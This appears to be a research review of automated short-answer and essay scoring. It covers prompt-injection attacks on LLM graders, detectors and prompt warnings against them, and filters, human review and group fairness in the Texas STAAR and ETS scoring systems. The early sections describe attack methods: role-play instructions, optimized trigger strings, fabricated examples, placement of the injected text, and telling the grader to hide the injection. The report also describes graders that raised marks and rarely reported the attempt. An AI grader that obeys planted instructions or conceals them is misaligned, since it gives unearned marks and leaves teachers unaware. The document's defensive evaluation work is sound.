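Given the average success rate of 56.9%, the effect would be real for 52% of answers if the noise rate were 10%, and for 46% if it were 20%. Noise therefore can't explain the overall result, and it certainly can't explain gains of half the scale.

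Chance could explain some of the weaker results. On the artificial intelligence questions, the machine-refined text "succeeded" against GPT-5 mini 28.8% of the time, but the average gain was only 3% of the scale, a difference that would turn up by chance about one time in ten (*p* = 0.096). If each success was a rise of one point on a scale of 0 to 3, the rises alone would have added 9.6%. Other scores must then have fallen by enough to cancel most of that, as if one answer in five had lost a point, so a student who used this text would have risked a lower score.

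Li, Filippov and colleagues graded each answer five times and averaged the results, which makes the estimates steadier but doesn't remove the bias if each run counts small random rises in score as successes. Comparing the five gradings of the unchanged answers would show how often scores rise by chance, but the paper doesn't report this.

One figure from the paper's defence tests suggests that the noise was small. When the researchers added warnings to the grading prompt, scores for ordinary answers changed by less than 1%. The paper defines this as the average change per answer, ignoring direction, so it should include random changes. On a scale of 0 to 3, it would mean that fewer than 3 answers in 100 moved by a point. That is surprisingly steady for graders running at default settings, and hard to reconcile with the result for GPT-5 mini unless the injected text itself pushed some scores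 up and others down.

### Larger models and a control group

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Wharton School, deals with noise more directly. It compares papers that contain an injection with the same papers left unchanged, and each model graded every version ten times. Random variation affects both groups, so it shouldn't produce a difference in their average grades.

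The test used 72 university student papers and 72 research papers, all longer than a short answer and marked from 0 to 10. The injection was either a single sentence or a long paragraph claiming authority over all other instructions, and it appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. In roughly 40,000 gradings, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro raised their scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of 10.

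Most of the risk came from particular combinations of model and text position. Scores from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 hardly changed in any condition. Gemini 3 Pro added more than a point to the scores of the long research papers when the inserted paragraph was at the beginning or in the middle, but nothing when it was at the end. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, added nearly two points on average and was most vulnerable to a long paragraph at the end. A student would therefore need to know which model was marking to know where to put the text.

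These results are much more reassuring than those of Li, Filippov and colleagues. Noise isn't the main reason for the difference, because the two studies also disagree about average gains. Much of the difference probably comes from the models. Li, Filippov and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which schools may well choose for marking thousands of answers, while Wanjura and colleagues mostly used the companies' larger models. The length of the work may also matter, since an added paragraph is a small part of a research paper but can be most of a short answer. Wanjura and colleagues tested only direct orders, so their results don't show whether Claude Opus 4.5 would resist fabricated examples any better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

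The three larger models mentioned the injection in only 1.4% of cases, and GPT-4o mini never did. The long paragraph told the model not to mention the injection, which may be why models mentioned it less often (0.6% of cases) than they mentioned the single sentence (2.3%). A teacher who reads only the marks and comments would therefore seldom learn that a student had tried to cheat, even when the attempt failed.

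Newer models aren't always better at resisting planted instructions. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, tests AI agents that come across such instructions while doing other work. On average, the instructions compromised 19.6% of runs. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4, but only 8.4% for the small GPT-5 Nano. None of the tasks involved grading, so the ranking may not apply to it. No published study seems to have tested injections on the leading models of late 2026 as they graded student work.

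### Open models and a measure of stealth

*GradingAttack*, published in February 2026 by a different team whose first author is also named Li, tested seven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It used five datasets, but only SciEntsBank contains answers by real students. The other four are collections of mathematics problems, for which 42 language models wrote the answers.

The study compared two main methods. The first, like the trigger search on older scorers, looks for a 20-token string that pushes the grader towards a chosen mark. The second is a short role-play instruction to pretend that the answer is right. The table shows the percentage of SciEntsBank gradings in which the grader gave the mark the attacker wanted.

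| Model | Optimized string | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.2 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 7.2 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.7 | 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 25.6 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| InternLM2.5-7B-Chat | 21.5 | 25.7 |

The first two rows compare Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is the same model after further training to follow instructions. The role-play text worked about 24 times as often on the Instruct version. The training that makes a model useful as a grader also seems to make it follow instructions in a student's answer. It doesn't always have this effect, since the role-play text mostly failed on Llama, which has had similar training.

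These percentages probably overstate the attacks' effect, because a grader may give the mark the attacker wants without any attack. On one set of mathematics problems, the role-play text had a success rate of about 50%, but it changed the mark from wrong to right for only a little over 35% of wrong answers.

*GradingAttack* also proposes a score for how well an attack stays hidden. By "hidden", it means that the grader's overall accuracy hardly changes, so that someone who checks the accuracy won't notice. If $s$ is the success rate and $r$ is the accuracy after the attack divided by the accuracy before it, capped at 0.99, the settings in the paper reduce the formula to

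$$\text{CAS} = \frac{\sqrt{s}}{\pi\sqrt{r\,(1-r)}}.$$

An attack with a 25% success rate scores 1.60 if it leaves accuracy almost unchanged ($r$ = 0.99) and 0.40 if it cuts accuracy by a fifth ($r$ = 0.8). But the formula is symmetrical around $r$ = 0.5, so an attack with the same success rate that cuts accuracy by four-fifths ($r$ = 0.2) also scores 0.40, even though anyone checking would notice it at once. The optimized strings scored higher on average than the role-play text on all five datasets, but they also changed far fewer marks, which by itself helps to keep accuracy steady.

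In a classroom, the grader's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether cheating will be noticed. If one student in a class of 30 cheats, accuracy will hardly change, however crude the method. Detection depends more on whether anyone reads the answer, because a string of unrelated tokens is easy to spot. The study also found that an attack stays better hidden if it turns some right answers into wrong ones as well, but no student would want to do that to their own work.

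Li, Filippov and colleagues criticize *GradingAttack* for measuring success only by the loss of accuracy, although students want higher marks, and for assuming that the attacker knows the question or the details of the system. The first criticism isn't quite fair, because the study also reports how often the grader gave the mark the attacker wanted. The second is stronger, because the search for an optimized string needs the full grading prompt and the model's gradients, which a student taking an exam wouldn't have.

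Even the role-play text was unrealistic in the main tests, because the researchers added it to the end of the whole grading prompt, where a student can't write. On a set of Chinese college entrance exam problems, its success rate was 49% in that position, but 30% directly after the student's answer and 15% directly before it.

### Warning the grader

The easiest defence is to add a warning to the grading prompt. Li, Filippov and colleagues tried three kinds, separately and then together. In the first, they put clear markers around the student's answer and told the grader to treat everything between the markers as untrusted. In the second, placed after the answer, they listed common tricks to ignore. In the third, at the end of the prompt, they repeated that only the official rubric counts and told the grader to give the lowest mark to an answer that contains only manipulation.

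The researchers' other defence was a separate detector that reads the answer first and blocks it if it seems to contain a prompt injection. They also trained no new model for this defence. The best detector was PIGuard, an existing program. To compare it with the warnings, they assumed that every blocked answer would get the score it would have had without the added text. In practice, someone would have to remove the injection or mark the answer by hand.

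The table shows the percentage of attacks that still raised the score.

| Grader | Instructions: no defence | Instructions: warning | Instructions: detector | Examples: warning | Examples: detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 77 | 54 | 6 | 73 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88 | 56 | 22 | 56 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 40 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60 | 23 | 4 | 84 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 95 | 7 | 73 | 18 |

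"Instructions" refers to handwritten instructions, and "examples" refers to fabricated examples. Averaged over all three methods, including machine-refined text, between 44% and 63% of attacks still succeeded against each warned grader except Claude, against which 16% succeeded.

Warning the grader to ignore instructions helped against direct instructions, most of all with Qwen3-4B, but did little against fabricated examples, because they contain no instructions to ignore. Without a warning, the examples succeeded 58% of the time against Gemini, 85% against Qwen and 47% against Claude. The warning lowered these rates by one to seven percentage points.

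The position of the warning may matter. Li, Filippov and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B's attention to each sentence, meaning how heavily the network weighted it while producing the mark. The warning before the answer reduced attention to the injected instruction by 54.5%, compared with about 28% and 32% for the two later warnings. The researchers suggest that an early warning affects how the model interprets the answer from the start. This is plausible, but attention is only a rough guide to what determines a model's output, and the three warnings differed in content as well as position.

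### Detecting injections before grading

PIGuard did better than the warnings because it caught most attacks: 94% of the handwritten instructions, 88% of the machine-refined texts and 78% of the fabricated examples. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged only about 0.4% of ordinary answers in the tests with handwritten instructions, though the rate reached about 1.4% on the artificial intelligence questions with GPT-5 mini as the grader.

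The detector's results for fabricated examples depended heavily on the subject. With GPT-5 mini as the grader, it detected 96% of them in chemistry and 92% in artificial intelligence, but 74% in essays and only 51% in earth science. An average across subjects could therefore make an earth science teacher too confident in the detector.

Another detector, OSS-Guard, which follows a written policy describing what to block, protected against a narrow range of attacks. It caught 96% of the handwritten instructions, slightly more than PIGuard, and would have ranked first in a test that used only those. But it caught only 6.5% of the machine-refined texts and 3.3% of the fabricated examples.

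The researchers also noticed that a manipulated grader sometimes writes in its explanation that it is following new instructions, so they used a second detector to look for such remarks before releasing a mark. This can catch an injection that the first detector missed, but Wanjura and colleagues found that many graders do not mention the instructions. A student can also tell the grader not to mention them, as the texts in *When AI Is Fooled* did.

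None of these tests measured how well the defences work against a student who knows about them. The attackers didn't adapt their texts to get past PIGuard, and the machine-refined text was refined against a grader without a detector. A school that runs a detector on every answer could at least send the flagged answers to a person.

### Has anyone tried it?

There seems to be no documented case of a student using a prompt injection on a grader, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. A student whose hidden text worked would have little reason to report it, and a teacher who never opens the file can't find it.

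People have hidden instructions to language models in research papers and court filings. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that Nikkei Asia found 17 scientific preprints with hidden instructions, some in white text, asking AI reviewers for positive reviews. This resembles an exam because the researchers wanted a good evaluation from a reader who might give the work to a language model. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews* (2025) notes that the first systematic search for such papers found many attempts but didn't investigate whether they worked. In August 2026, Techdirt reported that a man representing himself in a lawsuit had hidden instructions to AI systems in his court filings, and hid more after he was caught.

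The best-documented use of hidden text in schools is by a teacher. Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, put an invisible instruction into a midterm question to identify students who pasted the question into a chatbot. It caught 32 students, according to TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026).

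## How can gamed answers be caught without penalising unusual ones?

A detector for prompt injections can be strict, because honest students hardly ever write instructions to a grader. Most other gamed answers look more like honest ones. A keyword list can resemble the notes of a student who ran out of time, and random letters can resemble very bad spelling. In Ding and colleagues' tests, removing letter sequences from a scorer's features made it reject far more nonsense, but also disadvantaged students who spell badly.

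A testing programme can instead leave the scorer as it is and add filters that flag suspicious answers. The harm from a mistaken flag depends on what happens to the flagged answer.

### How often is a flag right?

Suppose 10,000 students answer a question and 100 of them try to game it. A filter catches 90% of the gamed answers and wrongly flags 3.6% of the honest ones, the same rate as Ding and colleagues' spelling filter. It flags 90 gamed answers and about 356 honest ones, so only about one in five flagged answers is gamed.

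If $b$ is the share of answers that are gamed, $r$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of honest answers it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}.$$

The next table keeps $r$ at 90% and varies the other two. The best prompt-injection detector had a false-flag rate of about 0.4%.

| Gamed answers in 10,000 | Flagged, if *f* = 3.6% | Share gamed | Flagged, if *f* = 0.4% | Share gamed |
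|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 369 | 2% | 49 | 18% |
| 100 | 446 | 20% | 130 | 69% |
| 500 | 792 | 57% | 488 | 92% |

When cheating is rare, even a good filter mostly flags honest students. In the original example, automatically giving every flagged answer a zero would punish 356 honest students to stop 90 cheats. If a person checked the flagged answers instead, they would read 446 answers, less than 5% of the total, and no honest student would have to lose a mark. That person should know that most flags are false.

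### Filters for essays and speech

*Atypical Inputs in Educational Applications* (Yoon, Cahill and colleagues, 2018) describes the filters in two ETS programs, one for essays and one for spoken English. Neither program marks short answers for content, but both must handle the same kinds of unusual response: silence or a blank page, another language, "I don't know", the question repeated, memorized text, an unrelated topic, and random typing.

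Different filters suit different problems. Memorized text often matches a test-preparation website or another student's answer, and random typing produces impossible sequences of parts of speech. Some filters flag an answer when a component, such as the parser, fails. Gamed answers are harder to detect this way because they may pass through every component normally and receive a higher score.

In the high-stakes English test that uses the essay program e-rater, a person reads every essay first. If that person finds the essay unscorable, it goes to a second person and e-rater never marks it. Otherwise e-rater runs its own filters, and any essay the filters flag goes to a person. The table covers more than 2 million essays, with final scores from 0 to 5.

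| Reason for the flag | Share of essays | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| A person found the essay unscorable | 0.47% | 0.04 |
| The program found it not to be English | 0.02% | 0.96 |
| Too different from the training essays | 0.95% | 2.65 |
| A component's output seemed unreliable | 0.06% | 1.09 |

The filter for essays unlike the training essays produces most of the automatic flags, about 19,000 in every 2 million essays. Those essays averaged 2.65, so an automatic zero would have been badly unfair. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that this filter sometimes flags reasonable essays, which they regard as erring on the side of caution. This is cautious only because a person then reads the flagged essays. The human flags look far more accurate, but the comparison favours people because they had already removed most of the real nonsense before the program's filters ran.

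The speech program marks practice tests without human involvement, and a flagged response gets no score. One version of its filter caught 80% of the unscorable recordings, and 83% of its flags were right. Yoon and colleagues then added a rule to catch recordings that the speech recognizer had probably misheard. With this rule, the filter caught 90% of the unscorable recordings, but only 66% of its flags were right, and it withheld scores from 77 of the 1,775 responses that people had been able to mark.

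Some of those 77 flags were useful. The program's scores for these responses differed from human scores by an average of 0.83 points on a scale of 1 to 4, compared with 0.48 for unflagged responses. Even an honest response can be unsuitable for the program to mark. These students needed a human marker, which a free-standing practice test doesn't have.

### Which answers people read in Texas

Texas has used an automated scoring engine on its state school tests, known as STAAR, since December 2023. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) says that the engine first scores every written answer in English, and trained human scorers then score at least 25% of them. The human score is always final. People score all the answers on the Spanish-language version.

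The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives detailed results for the reading and language tests. Cambium Assessment, which supplies the scoring engine, carried out the evaluation. The tests had eight essay questions and 16 short-answer questions. Eight of the short-answer questions asked about a reading passage and were scored for content. The other eight asked students to rewrite sentences clearly and correctly, so grammar and spelling mattered. The engine uses measures of spelling, grammar and meaning.

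Students wrote about 6.5 million short answers, and people marked 27.8% of them, for one of three reasons:

- random selection, to check the engine and the human scorers (9.8%)
- low confidence in the engine's mark (16.3%)
- a "condition code" for an unusual answer (1.6%)

The confidence measure comes from a separate statistical model, which uses the pattern of the engine's outputs to predict whether its mark will match the human one. The least certain tenth of answers go to human scorers, who don't see the engine's mark. The actual share was higher because the state replaced the engine's models after the test, and both the old and new versions could send answers to people.

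This measure finds answers that the engine marks badly. The engine gave exactly the human mark on 87.1% of the randomly selected short answers, but on only 72.5% of the low-confidence ones. Two human scorers also agreed less often on the low-confidence answers, 78.9% compared with 84.8%. Some of these answers are hard for anyone to mark, but the engine's agreement fell by more than twice as much. The measure is less certain to catch gaming, because a scorer that gives credit for vocabulary alone could assign high confidence to a good keyword list.

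### Automatic zeros

The agency's 2023 description says that answers with condition codes go to human scorers. The 2024 results show that this was true of only three of the nine codes. The other six led to a zero without anyone reading the answer:

- a blank answer
- a refusal, such as "I don't know", or nothing but symbols
- an answer of more than 30 characters, mostly in Spanish
- too few words (only for essays and sentence-rewriting questions)
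- the same text over and over
- text mostly copied from the passage or question (only for essays)

Together these rules gave a zero to about 1.8% of short answers. Most of the rules do little harm to honest students, since a blank page would earn no marks from a careful human reader either. The rule on repetition stops a trick that worked on the scorers Willms and Padó tested. It would also give a zero to a student who pasted a correct answer three times by accident, but the share of answers it affected rounds to 0.0% on every short question.

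The rule on copying applied to 3.9% of essays. Extending it to short answers would be risky, because a good answer to a reading question may be mostly a phrase from the passage. As a result, no filter stopped students from copying the question into a short-answer box, and the engine had to reject such answers.

California's interim tests treat condition codes similarly, even when a teacher does the marking. According to ETS's *Hand Scoring Condition Codes*, each code counts as a zero and doesn't appear in the student's results, so an unscorable answer looks the same there as an ordinary wrong one.

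One of the Texas codes that lead to human review is for unfamiliar vocabulary. It depends on the share of the answer's length made up of words from the engine's training answers. A single new word isn't enough to trigger it, though it is enough to trigger one of Ding and colleagues' filters. The final models gave this code to 59,477 short answers, and on every question expert scorers gave a zero to at least 99% of the flagged answers.

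That is far better than one flag in five, and the agency suggests that these answers might not need human review in future. But the rounded percentages imply that a few hundred of the flagged answers earned credit. Human review takes about 60,000 readings to preserve the credit for those few hundred. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on money, but without review, the students who lost credit would be the ones who use words the engine hasn't seen.

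### The worthless answers missing from the figures

A list of familiar keywords would pass the vocabulary filter. People also mark every answer in the random sample, so it should show how often the engine gives marks to such lists. However, the agreement figures exclude any answer that either the engine or a person gave a condition code. The human codes include "off topic", "indecipherable" and "does not write in prose".

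If the engine gives full marks to a list of keywords but a human scorer codes the answer as not being in prose, the answer is excluded, so a clear false acceptance doesn't count against the engine. The exclusions removed about 5,500 of the 635,000 randomly selected short answers, or 0.9%. Most were probably answers that the engine also gave no marks, such as blank or very short ones. Publishing how many of the excluded answers received marks from the engine would show how often these false acceptances occurred.

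Cambium also removes answers that human scorers gave condition codes before training the engine. This makes sense if the aim is to learn the difference between one point and two, but the tests on ASAP showed that training on worthless answers helps a scorer reject them. Without those answers in the training data, Cambium has to rely more on its filters to catch them.

### When schools ask for another reading

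A school district or parent in Texas can ask for a person to re-mark an answer, and the state waives the fee if the mark changes. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports 2,758 requests on the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. More than 13,300 scores rose in 2026, about one for every five requests. Computers had given 58% of the scores that rose, and people had given 42%.

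Schools request re-marking for answers that look wrong to them, so these figures don't show that the engine marks a fifth of all answers too low. Corrections only doubled from 2025 to 2026 while requests tripled, which suggests that schools were more selective in 2025. Human markers also disagree with each other. In 2024, two people gave the same mark to only about 76% of answers to the short reading questions. If the second person is as likely to give a higher mark as a lower one, re-marking would raise about 12% of the marks people gave to these answers.

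People marked only about 28% of answers in 2024, so their marks seem to be overrepresented among the corrections. But the engine sends people many of the borderline cases, so the split between 58% and 42% doesn't show that they make more mistakes.

Re-marking requests can correct false rejections but won't uncover gaming, because schools have no reason to complain about an undeserved pass. Requests also help only the students whose schools know they can ask. Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability told Menchaca that requests rose because superintendents talked to one another and the press covered the subject.

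Having people read every answer would be expensive. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 once the scoring engine was in use. The agency estimated in 2026 that marking by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results.

### Average scores and scoring errors

Filters and human review may still treat some groups of students worse than others. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the mark each answer received with the mark it deserved, group by group. Comparing the groups' average scores is a poor test, because one group may know less about the subject.

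An invented example shows how the two can differ. In one group 70% of answers are right, and in another 50% are. A scorer wrongly rejects 5% of right answers and wrongly accepts 15% of wrong ones, regardless of who wrote them. It passes 71% of the answers in the stronger group (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.15) and 55% in the weaker one. The weaker group gains more because it has more wrong answers to be accepted by mistake, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16. In general, if error rates are the same for both groups,

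$$\text{machine gap} = (1 - \text{false rejection rate} - \text{false acceptance rate}) \times \text{true gap}.$$

A smaller gap can therefore be a sign of a less accurate scorer. The scorer that Guo and colleagues trained only on English learners' answers was an extreme example of this.

Andersen, Mang and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Automatic Short Answer Scoring*, found the same pattern in German students' answers to PISA reading questions from 2015. Their most accurate scorer combined embeddings from RoBERTa with a standard classifier. It showed no noticeable difference between boys and girls, but it gave students who mainly spoke a foreign language at home slightly higher marks than their answers deserved. The researchers suggest that the scorer was worse at recognizing wrong answers, so groups with more wrong answers gained.

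### Top marks for English learners

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, found a gap that grew instead. They used five questions from California's Grade 8 science test, the same test that Guo and colleagues studied, and looked at who got the top mark of 2. To imitate a question with little data, they trained BERT on 1% of the available training answers, or about 1,400 per question, roughly 200 of them from English learners. On the test's median question, under 4% of learners' answers earn the top mark, so a scorer trained this way may have fewer than ten such answers to learn from.

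Human markers gave the top mark to a smaller share of English learners than of other students. The automatic scorers widened this gap on all five questions by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, which was 3.4% to 9.0% of the original gap.

An average change of 1.2 percentage points could affect a large share of the learners who deserve the top mark, because few earn it. If 4% deserve it and the whole change came from false rejections, nearly a third of those students would lose it. Some of the change may instead have come from undeserved top marks for other students, but Wang and colleagues don't report the two errors separately.

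Equal error rates would have narrowed the gap, so the scorers did make different errors for the two groups. They may still have marked equally good answers alike. A scorer is more likely to give two points to an answer that deserves one than to an answer that deserves zero. If other students wrote more one-point answers than English learners did, they would get more undeserved top marks even from a scorer that ignored their style. Comparing error rates among answers with the same human mark would distinguish unequal marking from a difference in the mix of answers. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues raise the related concern that lower accuracy on partly right answers may be unfair to students whose understanding is still developing.

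Wang and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by adding 20 top-scoring answers to the training data for each question. In their own method, GPT-4o rewrote the scientific content of another student's top-scoring answer in the style of an English learner. A second model discarded rewrites that didn't look like real student writing. The table shows results averaged over the five questions.

| Answers added to the training data | Growth of the gap in top marks (percentage points) |
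|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| Real top answers by English learners | 0.9 |
| Copies of the learners' top answers already there | 1.2 |
| Paraphrases of those answers | 1.3 |
| Other students' content in learners' style | 0.7 |

The rewritten answers appear to have worked best, though results varied considerably between training runs. On one question, the gap grew slightly more with rewritten answers than without them, and the same happened with real answers. Copies and paraphrases probably did little because they repeated the few ideas and phrasings the scorer had already been trained on.

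None of the methods noticeably changed overall agreement with human marks. For the rewritten answers, QWK changed by less than 0.003 on every question. QWK alone would therefore have shown neither the problem nor the improvement.

### Groups that an evaluation can miss

The Texas results by group look reassuring. On the two-point reading questions, the engine's exact agreement with human scorers was between 78.1% and 78.8% for each of seven groups: girls, boys, Black, Latino and white students, students from poorer families, and "emergent bilingual" students, who are still learning English. For the emergent bilingual students, QWK was 0.80 and the engine's average mark was almost the same as the human scorers'. These figures come from nearly 77,000 answers, so they are unlikely to have missed a large difference by chance.

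Even when the averages match, strong answers could be marked too low and weak ones too high, which is the kind of error Wang and colleagues looked for. The comparison also leaves out answers with condition codes, although students who are still learning English may be more likely to write very short answers or switch to Spanish.

None of these studies groups students by dialect or spelling ability. The closest evidence on writing quality comes from Feser and Tschisgale, who found that scorers tended to underrate the physics of students with weaker language. This is compatible with the German PISA result, because students who speak another language at home don't necessarily write badly. But a programme that checks only home language could miss native speakers who write badly.

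Results for one scorer may not hold for another. *A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage* (2021) compared three types of scorer that rated how well older primary-school pupils used evidence from a text in their essays. The scorers showed different biases by gender, race and family income.

### What a published evaluation should include

Most of Texas's criteria come from a 2012 paper by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. QWK between the engine and human scorers may be at most 0.10 below QWK between two people, and the average marks may differ by at most 0.15 standard deviations. For short answers, Texas also required exact agreement to be at most 5.25 percentage points below human agreement, a limit taken from the testing consortium PARCC.

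These limits are easier to meet when human scorers agree poorly with each other. On one Grade 4 reading question, two human scorers had a QWK of only 0.68, so an engine with 0.58 would have passed. The actual engine reached 0.74. The limit on average marks also allows noticeable differences. On a Grade 3 question, the engine averaged 0.91 points out of 2 and people averaged 0.81, which was within the limit.

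More importantly, all three criteria concern agreement on ordinary answers. The next table compares what the Texas report covers with what a school would need to know about ordinary, unusual and gamed answers.

| What to report | What Texas published for spring 2024 |
|---|---|
| Agreement with people on real answers | Exact agreement, QWK and average difference for every question |
| Marks given to worthless answers | Human marks for flagged answers, but no test with keyword lists, shuffled answers or copied text |
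| Changes in marks when only the wording changes | None |
| Scoring errors by group | Agreement and average difference for seven groups, but not separately for each human mark |

The missing rows have professional support. Yoon and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Zhang that calls detecting abnormal responses one of the most important requirements for a high-stakes scorer. Wang and colleagues cite the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three American professional associations in 2014, for the principle that a test of subject knowledge should keep unrelated language barriers from affecting the score. A rewording test directly measures one such barrier.

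The test with worthless answers should cover every question and include a fair number of answers, because even if a scorer rejects all of 300 keyword lists, its true acceptance rate for such lists could still be as high as about 1%. The evaluation should also report how many honest answers the filters flag, what human reviewers decide about them, and how many get a zero without anyone reading them.

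An evaluation also goes out of date when the scoring models change. Madnani, Cahill and Loukina, in their chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's book, say that developers must recheck accuracy, validity and fairness whenever they add or update a model, including supporting models such as a part-of-speech tagger. In Texas, Cambium retrained the engine on that spring's answers a few days after testing ended, then re-marked the answers with the new models, again checking their agreement with human scorers. Developers would have to retest resistance to gaming on the same schedule, because results for the old models might not apply to the ones that produced the students' marks.
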